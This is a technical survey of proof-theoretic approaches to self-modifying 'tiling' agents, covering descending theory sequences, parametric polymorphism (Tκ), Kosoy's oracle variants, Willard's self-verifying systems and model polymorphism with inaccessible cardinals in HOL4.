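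The positive result in the third row uses another nonstandard countdown. Pakhomov and Walsh add to EA a sentence φₙ that combines two claims. The first is that IΣ₂, a fragment of PA with induction for Σ₂ formulas, proves a false Σ₁ sentence by a proof with code p. The second is that adding Π₂-soundness to EA p − n times gives a Π₂-sound theory. IΣ₂ proves no false Σ₁ sentence, so p must be nonstandard, and p − n never reaches 0. The sentence φₙ is false, but it has no false Π₂ consequences.

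Fallenstein's device seems to give a fully sound version of this. Let θ(n) say that if n codes a ZFC-proof of a Σ₁ sentence, that sentence is true. Let Tₙ be PA plus the axiom "if θ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is Π₂-sound". Assume that ZFC proves no false Σ₁ sentence. PA can then verify θ(n) for each particular n, so each theory proves the next one Π₂-sound. The theories are sound for these reasons:

1. Work in ZFC, and suppose that θ fails somewhere, first at N. The extra axiom of T_N is then true because its condition is false, so T_N is sound. The theory above it is therefore sound too, and so on up to T₀.
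2. So ZFC proves that θ holds everywhere or T₀ is sound.
3. Suppose that T₀ proved a false Σ₁ sentence σ. Then ZFC + ¬σ would prove that T₀ is unsound, and hence that θ holds everywhere. Since it also has ¬σ, it would conclude that ZFC does not prove σ, which is to say that ZFC + ¬σ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC + ¬σ would be inconsistent. ZFC would then prove σ, contrary to the assumption.
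5. So T₀ is Π₂-sound. That T₁ is Π₂-sound is a Π₂ theorem of T₀, so it is true, and the same goes for T₂ and the rest. All the extra axioms are therefore true.

An agent with these theories can have the goal of answering every request eventually, without a deadline. This does not conflict with the button story. When agents can tell whether a proof exists, "agent m presses" is the Π₁ statement that a certain proof does not exist. "Some later agent presses" is then Σ₂, and the theories do not trust one another about Σ₂ sentences. If each agent has a computable time limit, the statement is only Σ₁, so Tₙ does prove that a later agent will press. In this case the theorem is true, because some agent must run out of time before it finds its proof, and press the button. An agent can run out of time because verifying θ(n) can take extremely long. The number n may code a proof that a very slow program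 halts, and PA then has to follow the program to its end.

The fourth row gives the limit for agents. For extensions of PA, this limit follows from the button story, which uses trust only for Σ₂ sentences. In his later survey, Walsh states it for extensions of BΣ₁, a theory between EA and PA, because the original proof over EA depended on a special definition of provability. He leaves open whether such a sequence exists if the program listing it may revise each entry finitely many times. An agent could not rely on such a list because it would never know whether the entry for its successor was final.

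The last row excludes every sequence, computable or not. Its proof, which *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021) repeats, again has a theory prove its own consistency. Let DS be the statement that a sequence as in the last row exists. Its negation is a theorem of ACA₀, because ACA₀ + DS is inconsistent:

1. Work in ACA₀ + DS, and take such a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on.
2. Let F say that there is a sequence starting with T₁ in which every theory extends ACA₀ and proves the next one Π¹₁-sound. F is true, since we can simply leave out T₀.
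3. F begins "there is a set" and continues in the language of arithmetic, so its negation is equivalent to a Π¹₁ sentence. T₀ proves no false Π¹₁ sentence, so it does not refute F. Hence T₀ + F is consistent.
4. T₀ proves that T₁ is Π¹₁-sound. Together with F, this gives DS again, with T₁ as the first theory.
5. So ACA₀ + DS is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a theory that proves this about itself is inconsistent.

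Arithmetical sentences count as Π¹₁, so this form of trust includes the arithmetical soundness schema and also covers claims about well-orderings. Walsh observes that when mathematicians show that one natural theory proves another consistent, they often show that it proves the other Π¹₁-sound as well. This may explain why nobody has encountered an infinite descent among theories used for other purposes. The sequences above all depend on a condition such as ψ, which was devised so that each theory could trust the next.

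Since there is no infinite descent, every Π¹₁-sound extension of ACA₀ has an ordinal rank, the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of every such theory it proves Π¹₁-sound. Pakhomov and Walsh show that this rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal for every Π¹₁-sound extension of ACA₀⁺, which adds to ACA₀ an axiom that allows a basic set construction to be repeated ω times. So within this class, an agent that demands Π¹₁-trust must give its successor a theory with a smaller proof-theoretic ordinal, and after finitely many handovers no theory in the class is left.

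## Parametric polymorphism: one theory with an unspecified number of steps

In a descending sequence, every agent works in a different theory from its builder. Benja Fallenstein found a way to give all generations the same theory. This theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number, and an agent may rely on its successor's proofs only after lowering κ by one. MIRI's *2013 in Review* lists this approach among the three problems that showed the most progress at a three-week workshop in April 2013. According to the announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined their paper on tiling agents at the same workshop and included the approach in it.

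### The theory Tκ

The language of Tκ is that of arithmetic plus the symbol κ. Its axioms are those of PA and, for every formula φ, including formulas that contain κ,

κ > 0 → ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)[κ−1]).

Here □ means provability in Tκ itself, and φ(x)[κ−1] is φ(x) with κ−1 in place of every κ. The diagonal lemma lets the axioms refer to the theory they belong to. For example, suppose Tκ proves "no accident happens before time κ". If κ > 0, the axiom then implies that no accident happens before time κ−1. When φ does not contain κ, the replacement changes nothing, and the axiom becomes the ordinary soundness schema with the condition κ > 0 in front.

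The name comes from programming. In 1967 Christopher Strachey distinguished two ways in which a program can handle several types of data. A function that computes the length of a list works the same way whatever the list contains, and Strachey called this parametric polymorphism. Addition is different, because a computer adds whole numbers by one procedure and decimals by another. A proof in Tκ resembles the length function, since it is a single text that is valid for every value of κ. (Universe polymorphism likewise lets a single proof serve for every universe level.)

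### Why Tκ is sound

Take the standard natural numbers and let κ stand for some particular number n. All the axioms of Tκ are then true, whichever n we choose. The proof is by induction on n:

1. Let κ be 0. The axioms of PA are true, and so are the extra axioms, because their condition κ > 0 is false.
2. Suppose that the axioms are true when κ is n. Then every theorem of Tκ is true when κ is n.
3. Now let κ be n+1, and suppose that Tκ proves φ(x) for some number x. By line 2, φ(x) is true when κ is n. But κ−1 now equals n, so φ(x)[κ−1] is true. The extra axioms are therefore true when κ is n+1.

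So Tκ is consistent, and its theorems without κ are true statements about numbers. A theorem that contains κ is true for every value of κ. Tκ therefore proves no upper bound on κ. For example, it does not prove κ < 1000, since that is false when κ is 1000. It does not prove κ > 0 either, since that is false when κ is 0.

Löb's theorem would make Tκ inconsistent if Tκ proved □A → A for every A. For a sentence A without κ, Tκ proves only κ > 0 → (□A → A), and it cannot remove the condition. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence B equivalent to □B → A. In Tκ, the reflection step proves only κ > 0 → B, but the argument requires a proof of B. Applying the axiom to this weaker theorem proves only κ > 1 → B. Each attempt to complete the argument raises the number by one, as with the numbered reflection rule in Nuprl.

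Adding κ > 0 as an axiom does not avoid this. If □ still refers to provability in Tκ, the enlarged theory proves □A → A for every sentence A without κ, but it does not prove the same schema for its own provability. If we change □ to refer to provability in the enlarged theory, that theory proves □A → A for every such A, and is therefore inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

### Two generations of agents

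To use Tκ, an agent has to pursue a goal with a time limit of κ. Suppose that time passes in ticks 0, 1, 2 and so on, and that a series of agents runs a chemical plant. An agent that acts at time t may perform an action b only if Tκ proves:

"If the agent does b, no accident happens at any time from t to t+κ."

If the agent finds no such proof, it shuts the plant down, and we assume that PA proves a shutdown to be safe. At time 0, agent A considers building agent B, which will follow the same rule at time 1. A can reason in Tκ like this:

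1. Building B causes no accident at time 0. If κ = 0, that is all A has to show.
2. Suppose that κ > 0. At time 1, B either shuts the plant down, which is safe, or does some b for which Tκ proves "if B does b, no accident happens from time 1 to time 1+κ".
3. Apply the axiom, with b as the variable x. If B does b, no accident happens from time 1 to time 1+(κ−1), which is time κ.
4. Together with line 1, this shows that if A builds B, no accident happens from time 0 to time κ.

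This is what the rule requires, so A may build B. In line 3, the axiom replaces κ in the statement about accidents but leaves "B does b" unchanged. B's program searches for proofs that contain the symbol κ, but its behavior never depends on the value of κ.

At time 1, B considers building C, which will act at time 2. C needs a proof that no accident happens from time 2 to time 2+κ. After lowering κ by one, B can rely on this from time 2 to time 1+κ, which is as far as B's own rule requires. B's proof is the same as A's with every time increased by one, and later agents can do the same.

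The one-tick delay makes up for the lost unit of κ. If B also acted at time 0, line 3 would cover only times 0 to κ−1, and A could not rule out an accident at time κ. The designer therefore has to choose ticks short enough that every agent acts at least one tick after its builder.

Suppose κ is 5. A then has to show that the plant is safe from time 0 to time 5. It relies on B from time 1 to time 5, as though κ were 4 for B. B's successor needs to be reliable from time 2 to time 5, and the agent at time 5 needs to be reliable only for that tick. A doesn't have to show anything about what the agent at time 6 does.

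But A cannot exploit this limit. Suppose that some action would cause an accident at time 7. Then the statement that the plant is safe from time 0 to time κ is false when κ is 7, so Tκ does not prove it and A may not perform the action. The same holds for an accident at any other time. From outside, we can conclude that the agents never cause an accident, because each proof they find is correct for every value of κ.

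### How much strength is lost

The 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presents this design as a way to avoid losing strength from one generation to the next. B uses the same axioms and rule as A and can approve any plan that A could have approved one tick earlier, provided everything in the plan also happens one tick later.

After the December 2013 workshop, however, Fallenstein wrote a note that MIRI lists as *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism*. Fallenstein's post *Results from MIRI's December workshop* describes this note and six other reports as written up in "quick and somewhat dirty form".

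The size of the decrease follows from the axioms. Write PA+n, as before, for PA with n soundness schemas added one after another. **Tκ with the assumption κ ≥ n proves exactly the same sentences without κ as PA+n.** To show that it proves at least as much:

1. Tκ contains PA, so the claim holds for n = 0.
2. Suppose that it holds for n, and that PA+n proves φ(x), where φ does not contain κ. Then Tκ proves "if κ ≥ n, then φ(x)".
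3. Now assume κ ≥ n+1 and apply the axiom. It gives "if κ−1 ≥ n, then φ(x)", and hence φ(x).
4. So Tκ with κ ≥ n+1 proves the soundness schema for PA+n, and therefore everything that PA+(n+1) proves.

To show that it proves no more, we take any proof from Tκ and κ ≥ n, and replace κ with n. For n = 0, the extra axioms all have a false condition, so we get a proof in PA. For n = 1, they take the form "if Tκ proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds with 0 for κ". By the case n = 0, PA proves φ(x) with 0 for κ whenever Tκ proves φ(x), and PA+1 proves that PA is sound, so PA+1 proves these axioms. Larger values of n work the same way.

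Without any assumption about κ, Tκ proves the same arithmetic as PA. With κ ≥ 1, it proves Goodstein's theorem. With κ ≥ n+1, it proves that Tκ with κ ≥ n is consistent, and for each sentence φ without κ, it proves that if Tκ with κ ≥ n proves φ, then φ holds. The proof-theoretic ordinal rises with n, from ε₀ to ε₁, ε₂ and so on.

An agent can assume κ ≥ n when it considers dangers n ticks away. An accident two ticks from now matters only if κ ≥ 2, and in that case the agent can use any theorem of PA+2 to rule it out. It has to rule out an accident one tick away with PA+1, and an immediate one with PA alone.

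Suppose the plant has a gate that must stay shut. Someone proposes to connect it to a keyboard so that it will open at time 2 if the typed number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA+1. This is safe if PA+1 is consistent. At time 0, A can approve the connection, because PA+2 proves that PA+1 is consistent. At time 1, B cannot approve the same connection, because the gate would open only one tick later and PA+1 does not prove its own consistency. B could approve it if the gate were set to open at time 3.

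Whether strength is lost thus depends on how we measure time. Every generation has the same theorems available for a danger at a fixed distance from the present, but for a danger at a fixed date, each generation has one soundness schema fewer than the one before. Still, the chain does not end as it did in the hierarchy PA+n. The last agent before the fixed date can build a successor because the successor's actions lie in the future.

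### What the agent believes about κ

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff objected to their own use of κ. Outsiders know that Tκ is true for every value of κ, so no particular value is the right one. But the agent reasons as though κ were a definite, unknown finite number, after which its goal no longer matters.

Nate Soares of MIRI described the resulting beliefs in a discussion of Vanessa Kosoy's post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*. The agent never discovers anything about κ. It thinks agents that act after step κ might be using an inconsistent theory, but it can still build successors because it cares only about what happens up to step κ.

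This is an odd reason for acting safely, and it could fail if the agent's axioms changed. Suppose the agent acquired the axiom κ < 1000. Its theory would still be consistent, since the axioms of Tκ and the new one are all true when κ is 0. But at time 0 it could now approve an action that causes an accident at time 1000. The design's safety depends on the agent never gaining an upper bound on κ.

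The other objection is that the agent cannot conclude, as outsiders can, that no accident ever happens. It can prove that the plant is safe up to time κ, but "no accident ever happens" does not contain κ, so Tκ proves it only if PA already does. To infer it from the agents' design, we have to see that Tκ is true for every value of κ, which Tκ cannot prove about itself.

### Kosoy's variants

The limit of κ ticks is a greater problem for an agent that compares expected benefits instead of looking for a safe action. If everything of value has to happen before time κ and the agent knows nothing about κ, it cannot usefully estimate how much value a plan will produce. Kosoy therefore separated κ from time. In her version, the agent can ask an oracle whether κ > n for any n. The oracle always answers yes, although the agent assumes that κ is finite, which means the answer must be no for large enough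 n.

The agent may do b if Tκ proves "if κ > n and the agent does b, then G" for some n that the oracle has confirmed. G no longer needs a time limit. A successor B follows nearly the same rule, except that when the oracle confirms κ > n, B may assume only κ+1 > n in its proofs. (It also reads κ as κ+1 wherever κ occurs in G or in B's own actions, which depend on the oracle.) This adjustment has the same function as the one-tick delay:

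1. B does b only if the oracle has confirmed κ > n and Tκ proves "if κ+1 > n and B does b, then G".
2. If κ > 0, the axiom replaces κ with κ−1 and gives "if κ > n and B does b, then G".
3. The oracle has confirmed κ > n, so G follows.

A must also prove that G is achieved if B finds no permitted action and takes a default action instead. A then needs only the oracle's answer that κ > 0 before it may build B.

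Kosoy says that this version does not "lose proof strength". Each generation can have any n confirmed and then use the theorems of PA+n, however soon the danger is. But she accepts Soares's suspicion that it is vulnerable to the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is for some agent to press a button, and pressing it is the default action. Each agent can prove that if κ is finite, some agent will eventually get the answer no and press the button, so each one leaves the button to its successor. The agents' arithmetic is correct, but they are wrong about the real oracle, which never answers no, so nobody presses the button.

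Kosoy's remedy is to allow only goals whose failure would show after finitely many steps. In one of her examples, agent m has to output m²+1, and the first agent to depart from this must output 0. The argument that such goals are really achieved goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the agents fail. Then their first N actions, for some N, already make success impossible.
2. Those N agents asked the oracle only finitely many questions. Choose a number larger than any they asked about, and let κ be that number. A truthful oracle would have given them the same answers.
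3. The proof on which the first agent acted is correct for this κ, so agents with the truthful oracle achieve the goal.
4. But their first N actions are the same as those of the real agents, which make success impossible. So the real agents do not fail.

The restriction excludes the goal "somebody presses the button", because success is still possible after any finite number of agents have left the button alone. It still allows "somebody presses the button by noon".

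Soares wondered whether the oracle was just Herreshoff's descending sequence in another form, with the oracle's answers serving as the condition ψ(n). Kosoy replied that her agent never proves κ > n; its program permits it to act on the oracle's answers. She considered it an advantage that nobody has to choose an arbitrary unprovable formula, such as the consistency of ZF. However, each successor must have access to a working oracle. This is no problem if the agent reprograms its existing hardware, but Kosoy did not claim to have fully solved how to check a new device.

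She also tried to remove the belief that the series of agents must effectively end. She proposed letting κ stand for an ordinal, so that an agent could prove the series infinite by verifying that κ is at least ω. She later withdrew this version because the proof had to replace κ with its predecessor, and the agent cannot know that κ has one, since limit ordinals such as ω do not.

Soares's note *Fallenstein's Monster* sketches another way to use ordinals, which Fallenstein found. This method can express the goal of eventually getting something done, with the deadline left open for some time. Similarly, an agent at PA+(ω+1) can leave the choice of a finite number to its successor.

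### Willard's self-verifying systems

All the constructions so far start from a theory that contains PA or something close to it. Some weaker theories are consistent and prove their own consistency, so an agent might hope to use one without a descending series or a parameter. Willard (2001) constructs several in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*.

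An axiom that asserts a theory's own consistency is easy to write. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence equivalent to "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this sentence". Adding this sentence to PA makes the theory inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem. Willard avoids the contradiction by dropping the assumption that numbers can always grow.

PA proves that addition and multiplication are total, meaning that any two numbers have a sum and a product. Willard's systems use subtraction and division instead, along with a few other operations whose result is never larger than the largest input. They can still express many facts about addition. For example, "if z ≥ x and z − x = y, then z − y = x" states part of the fact that x + y = y + x, without implying that every x and y have a sum. In this form, a system can include all the purely universal theorems of PA, or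 of any consistent extension of PA.

How much growth the theory has to give up depends on which proofs its consistency statement covers. Ordinary proofs can establish a lemma and then apply it, but cut-free proofs cannot, so they may be enormously longer. If the consistency statement covers only cut-free proofs, Willard's systems can keep the totality of addition but must give up that of multiplication. If it covers ordinary proofs, they give up both.

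Pavel Pudlák showed that no consistent theory with total addition and multiplication proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs. Robert Solovay extended this to theories that have all of PA's universal theorems about subtraction and division and prove that every number has a successor, even if they don't prove that addition and multiplication are total. So if one of Willard's systems proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs, it cannot prove that every number has a successor.

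Consistency is also less useful to an agent in Willard's systems than it is in PA. The usual step from a theory's consistency to the truth of its Π1 theorems turns a counterexample into a proof of the theorem's negation. The code of that proof is much larger than the counterexample, and Willard's systems cannot show that numbers that large always exist. Willard confirms the limitation with a version of Löb's theorem, which shows that if one of these theories is consistent and has PA's universal theorems about subtraction and division, it cannot prove □A → A for every universal sentence A.

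They do prove a restricted form of reflection. In the version for ordinary proofs, a number x is "tangible" if some number is larger than x+1. If the theory proves a sentence, then for every tangible x the sentence is true when its unbounded "for all" quantifiers are limited to numbers up to x. An agent with a proof that no accident ever happens could thus infer that none happens up to any tangible time. We know that every number is tangible, so this amounts to safety for ever. The agent cannot prove that it does, just as an agent that uses Tκ cannot infer "safe for ever" from "safe up to time κ".

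An agent whose rule demands a proof of permanent safety therefore cannot use this principle alone to approve a successor with the same rule. Demanding safety only up to every tangible time does not help either, because the principle would then restrict the successor's guarantee a second time. The restriction has no effect on sentences that claim only that some number exists. For each such sentence, Willard's systems prove that it is true if they can prove it. Fallenstein's sequence of consistency statements, by contrast, is weakest for these sentences.

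Bak, in *On the Löbian obstacle*, complains that MIRI concentrated on systems as strong as PA without giving a reason, and gave Willard's systems "just a brief mention". He proposes looking for systems that prove their own consistency and are practical for everyday programming. His candidates are the calculus of constructions and other languages in which every computation ends. Willard's systems prove their own consistency but would be hard to use for everyday programming. A programmer verifying a function that squares its input could not prove in any of them that every number has a square. Rocq's theory is practical, but by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove its own consistency.

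## Model polymorphism in HOL: nested inaccessible cardinals

Fallenstein and Soares's 2015 report on Vingean reflection describes model polymorphism, a relative of Tκ. Its parameter counts large cardinals, and each value has its own model. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented it in the proof assistant HOL4 that year, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*. According to MIRI's *New paper*, Fallenstein was concerned that people who worked only on the mathematics might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie.

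### A reflection principle for one step

Fallenstein and Kumar use HOL as both the outer and the inner theory. If φ is a formula of outer HOL, ⌜φ⌝ is the matching formula of inner HOL, which outer HOL handles as data, a tree of symbols. Their first principle says:

**If the type µ is strongly inaccessible and larger than ind, and inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then φ.**

Here µ is a type variable and ind is the type of individuals. HOL cannot express "there is a type such that…", so the large cardinal assumption is stated as a hypothesis about µ. The formula φ must not contain µ.

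The proof has two parts. One is the soundness theorem of Kumar and colleagues, by which everything that inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. To use it, Fallenstein and Kumar need a model, and they build one from µ. A strongly inaccessible cardinal has exactly as many smaller subsets as it has elements, so we can pair each element b of µ with one such subset. Call a a member of b if a lies in the subset paired with b. This relation satisfies the set-theory axioms that the soundness theorem requires. For example, if b is paired with a subset s, the power set of s is still smaller than µ, so the elements that represent subsets of s also form a set. (The binary-digit relation on the natural numbers works in the same way with finite subsets.)

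The other part connects this model with outer HOL. Truth in the model is useful only if ⌜φ⌝ means the same there as φ means outside. Fallenstein and Kumar define a function, to_inner, that sends each object of outer HOL to a copy among the sets in µ, matching the objects of each type one to one with the members of some set. They use HOL's choice operator to choose the matching, because any such matching will do except for truth values and functions, where the semantics of HOL fixes which sets must represent them.

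A program then goes through φ from its smallest parts upwards and proves a theorem about each part. For the term Suc x, the successor of x, it proves that the value of ⌜Suc x⌝ in the model is the copy of Suc x. For a function applied to an argument, it combines the theorems it has already proved about each.

These theorems hold only if the model gives every defined constant the right value. The program therefore repeats the user's definitions inside inner HOL and adjusts the model after each one. Polymorphism complicates this because a constant such as the length function for lists has infinitely many instances, one for lists of numbers, one for lists of truth values and so on. φ contains only finitely many of these instances, and the program adjusts the model only for those. To tell the instances apart, to_inner labels each one with its type. According to MIRI, HOL's polymorphism caused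 the most important difficulties that the earlier theoretical work had not made obvious.

The principle follows from the two parts:

1. Suppose that inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝.
2. By the soundness theorem, ⌜φ⌝ is true in the model built from µ.
3. By the correspondence, the truth value of ⌜φ⌝ in the model is the copy of the truth value of φ.
4. So φ is true.

The program can also prove an instance of the principle for a false φ. If µ is as assumed, this instance implies that inner HOL does not prove ⌜φ⌝.

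This gives more trust than adding one inaccessible to ZFC gives in ZFC, because that trust does not extend to every formula about arbitrary sets. A formula of HOL without type variables is only about particular types, such as numbers, sets of numbers, and functions between them. The model contains a full copy of each of these types, so the principle covers every such formula.

Fallenstein and Kumar also prove a uniform version, in which φ contains a variable v for a natural number and the inner proof concerns only the numeral for v's value. A prover that must approve a successor needs this version because a single theorem then covers successors that nobody has written yet.

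### Why the step does not repeat

The type µ has no copy inside itself. A copy would require a set x in µ with as many members as µ has elements. But every subset of x is also in µ, and by Cantor's theorem x has more subsets than members, so µ has more elements than x has members. If φ mentions µ, the program produces a useless theorem, with the false hypothesis that µ is smaller than µ.

Suppose someone wants to apply the principle twice. The inner proof of ⌜φ⌝ may use only the ordinary axioms of HOL, so it may not assume, as the outer argument does, that a strongly inaccessible type exists. Moving this assumption into the formula, so that φ is "if µ is strongly inaccessible, then ψ", does not help, because φ then mentions µ and the principle produces the useless hypothesis. If φ uses a different type variable ν in place of µ, the principle yields ψ, but only if ν and µ are both inaccessible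 and ν is smaller than µ. The outer argument must therefore assume two inaccessibles for the inner proof to assume one.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that some difference of this kind has to remain. If a system that replaces itself starts with a fixed number of inaccessibles, each successor must assume fewer than the one before. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) illustrates this descent with a theory T₁₀₀ that trusts T₉₉, which trusts T₉₈, and so on.

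### Counting the cardinals

Fallenstein and Kumar turn the number of inaccessibles into a variable. They define a formula LCA t P (for "large-cardinal assumption"), where t is a natural number and P is a type or a part of one:

- **LCA 0 P** says that P has at least as many elements as ind.
- **LCA (t+1) P** says that P is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset Q for which LCA t Q holds.

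LCA 1 µ means that µ is inaccessible and larger than ind, which is the hypothesis of the one-step principle. LCA 3 µ means that µ is the largest of three inaccessibles κ₁ < κ₂ < κ₃, with κ₁ larger than ind.

Let Safe t v be any formula about two numbers t and v that contains no type variables. The main theorem is:

**For every v, if inner HOL proves ⌜for all t, if LCA t µ, then Safe t v⌝, then for all t, if LCA (t+1) µ, then Safe t v.**

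The proof fixes t and assumes LCA (t+1) µ, so µ is inaccessible and has a smaller subset Q with LCA t Q. As in the one-step principle, µ provides a model of inner HOL. The inner formula also contains µ, but only as a type variable, and a theorem of HOL remains true whatever type we substitute for a variable. We can therefore interpret the inner µ as a set in the model with the size of Q. This set also satisfies LCA t inside the model, because the model's function types contain all functions between the sets concerned, so a set that is inaccessible outside the model is also inaccessible inside it. The inner theorem therefore makes ⌜Safe t v⌝ true in the model, and by the correspondence Safe t v is true outside.

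### An operating system that replaces itself

Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If it accepted every update, a new version could overwrite the file.

One way to protect the file is to forbid changes to the update mechanism. The mechanism then accepts an update only with a proof that the new version will leave the file alone until the next replacement, and it checks that the new version contains either an identical copy of the mechanism or no mechanism. The designers need to prove only once that the proof checker follows the rules of HOL and that HOL's theorems about the file are true. One inaccessible cardinal is enough for this, however many updates follow, but no update can improve the proof checker.

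To allow such improvements, the designers need a mechanism that accepts any new version with a proof of its safety, including the safety of whatever replacement mechanism it contains. Let v be a number that codes a version, and let Safe t v mean that v and the versions that come after it, through t updates, all leave the file alone. Safe 0 v covers only v itself, up to its first replacement. The mechanism installs v only if it receives an inner proof of

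⌜for all t, if LCA t µ, then Safe t v⌝.

Suppose the designers want a guarantee for three updates of the first version, v₀. They assume LCA 3 µ, with inaccessibles κ₁ < κ₂ < κ₃ and µ of size κ₃. They check v₀'s code by ordinary means. If v₀ installs v₁, it has checked a proof of the formula above for v₁. The designers do not know this proof, but the main theorem applies to any v. A type of size κ₃ provides a model of inner HOL in which µ has size κ₂. LCA 2 µ is true there, so Safe 2 v₁ is true.

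The same reasoning appears inside the proof that v₁'s programmers had to supply, with one cardinal fewer. They could assume LCA 2 µ when they proved Safe 2 v₁, and they needed Safe 1 v₂ for any v₂ that v₁ might install. The whole sequence looks like this:

| Version | Guarantee needed | Assumption available | Size of µ in the model used for the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Safe 3 v₀ | LCA 3 µ | κ₂ |
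| v₁ | Safe 2 v₁ | LCA 2 µ | κ₁ |
| v₂ | Safe 1 v₂ | LCA 1 µ | the size of ind, or anything from there up to κ₁ |
| v₃ | Safe 0 v₃ | LCA 0 µ | no further model needed |

With t = 3, no inaccessibles remain at v₃, but the guarantee covers no updates beyond that point. To learn anything about a fourth update, the designers would have to start with LCA 4 µ.

### Why the required proof never changes

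The number 3 occurs nowhere in v₀'s code. The mechanism requires a proof for all t, and v₁'s mechanism can require a proof of exactly the same formula about v₂. Whoever writes a version v with this mechanism can prove it acceptable in HOL as follows:

1. For t = 0, verify that v leaves the file alone until its first replacement.
2. For t = s+1, assume LCA (s+1) µ, and let w be any version that v might install.
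3. Since v installs w only after checking a proof, inner HOL proves ⌜for all t, if LCA t µ, then Safe t w⌝.
4. By the main theorem and LCA (s+1) µ, Safe s w holds.
5. This is true of every such w, so Safe (s+1) v holds.

The main theorem raises the number in LCA by one at line 4, but w has one fewer update to cover than v, so the changes cancel out. All five lines are ordinary HOL, because the cardinals occur only as hypotheses. Inner HOL is the same logic and can prove the main theorem about its own inner copy. The programmers of v₁, v₂ and all later versions can therefore reuse the argument.

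Coming later in the series does not make a version accept fewer updates. But, as with Tκ, a danger at a fixed date can become impossible to rule out in a later version. Suppose v₀ has a scheduled job that will overwrite the file after the third update if a user has typed in a proof of a contradiction from HOL and LCA 2 µ. The designers can prove this job harmless, because it matters only when t is at least 3, and LCA 3 µ implies that no such contradiction exists. For v₁ the same job is only two updates away. Its programmers would have to prove from LCA 2 µ that HOL with LCA 2 µ is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if the theory is consistent. So v₀ could not install a v₁ that kept the job on its original date, but it could install one that postponed the job by one update.

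The programmers of v₁ also cannot prove "for all t, Safe t v₁" without the condition LCA t µ, unless they have some other argument for it. They are like an agent that uses Tκ and can prove only that the plant is safe up to time κ. But for the designers of v₀, t is an ordinary variable that ranges over all numbers. If they accept enough inaccessibles, they can remove the condition and conclude that no series of updates, however long, will overwrite the file.

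### How many inaccessibles are enough

To draw that conclusion for one fixed µ, the designers need LCA t µ for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar remark that a model of HOL in which this holds is easy to construct in ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal, which they describe as an inaccessible κ with κ inaccessibles up to it. The usual definition also requires every closed unbounded subset of κ to contain an inaccessible. Fallenstein and Kumar call the Mahlo assumption "much stronger" than they need, and mention that it is not uncommon in set theory and that work on induction-recursion in type theory also uses it.

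If there is an inaccessible cardinal κ with infinitely many inaccessibles below it, then HOL has a model in which LCA t µ holds for every t. Let κ₁ < κ₂ < κ₃ < … be the first infinitely many inaccessibles below κ, let µ have size κ, and let ind be countable. LCA 0 µ and LCA 1 µ clearly hold. For larger t, κ is the top cardinal and κ₁ to κₜ₋₁ are the other t − 1. ZFC proves that the types built from µ and ind also fit into a set, so this gives a model of HOL. The assumption cannot be weakened for a single µ, because if µ had only five inaccessibles below it, for example, LCA 7 µ would be false.

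The designers can drop even the top cardinal if they finish the argument in set theory. They have proved "if LCA t µ, then Safe t v₀" for an arbitrary type µ, and Safe t v₀ does not mention µ. So they can choose a different µ for each t: κ₁ for t = 1, κ₂ for t = 2, and so on. Infinitely many inaccessibles then suffice, with none above them all. HOL cannot express this choice of µ, because the type depends on the number t. If the designers want a guarantee for only the first thousand updates, a thousand inaccessibles are enough.

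Inaccessibles may not be necessary. Fallenstein and Kumar say that a model of HOL requires strictly less than their assumption. They chose it because set theorists know it well, so deriving the set-theory axioms from it gives some assurance that those axioms were stated correctly. Harrison's weaker axiom I was enough for his consistency proof. If LCA counted cardinals like the one in that axiom instead of inaccessibles, the argument should still work. Such a cardinal provides a set-theoretic model of HOL, with sets of every smaller size that can serve as the inner µ. ZFC proves that there are infinitely many such cardinals, so someone who accepts ZFC could then trust v₀ for every number of updates without assuming any large cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar did not carry out this version.

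A weaker kind of cardinal would not remove the need for the variable t. Suppose a mechanism required a proof of "if LCA t µ holds for every t, then Safe t v holds for every t". To approve an update, the designers would need a set Q smaller than µ for which LCA t Q also holds for every t. If µ is the smallest cardinal with this property, there is no such Q. For each t, some Q smaller than µ satisfies LCA t Q, but a larger t may require a larger Q. The proof of the main theorem therefore fixes t before picking a model, which is roughly where Fallenstein and Kumar say the name "model polymorphism" comes from.

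### Size and limits of the automation

The program that proves these theorems is about 1,800 lines of ML, the language HOL4 is written in, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script. The code is public, in a repository called *hol-reflection*. Users must list the definitions their formula depends on, though the program helps them do this. They cannot add arbitrary axioms, since these could make the inner theory unsound.

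The main restriction on what users can state concerns type variables. In the one-step principle, φ may contain type variables other than µ, and each adds the hypothesis that the type is smaller than µ. In the main theorem for model polymorphism, Safe may not contain any type variables. A programmer can use the theorem for "reversing a list of numbers twice restores the list", but not for the same statement about lists of any type. This matters little for the file in the operating system, because claims about programs, files and times need only fixed types. It would matter more for a system whose specification included a general-purpose library.

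### What became of the self-modifying agent

An external reviewer, in reviews to which MIRI responded, pointed out that the paper contains no example of a system that uses the principle. Fallenstein and Kumar planned to build one next. According to *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Kumar, 2016), the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, recommended a grant of $36,750 for toy agents that reason about their own modifications.

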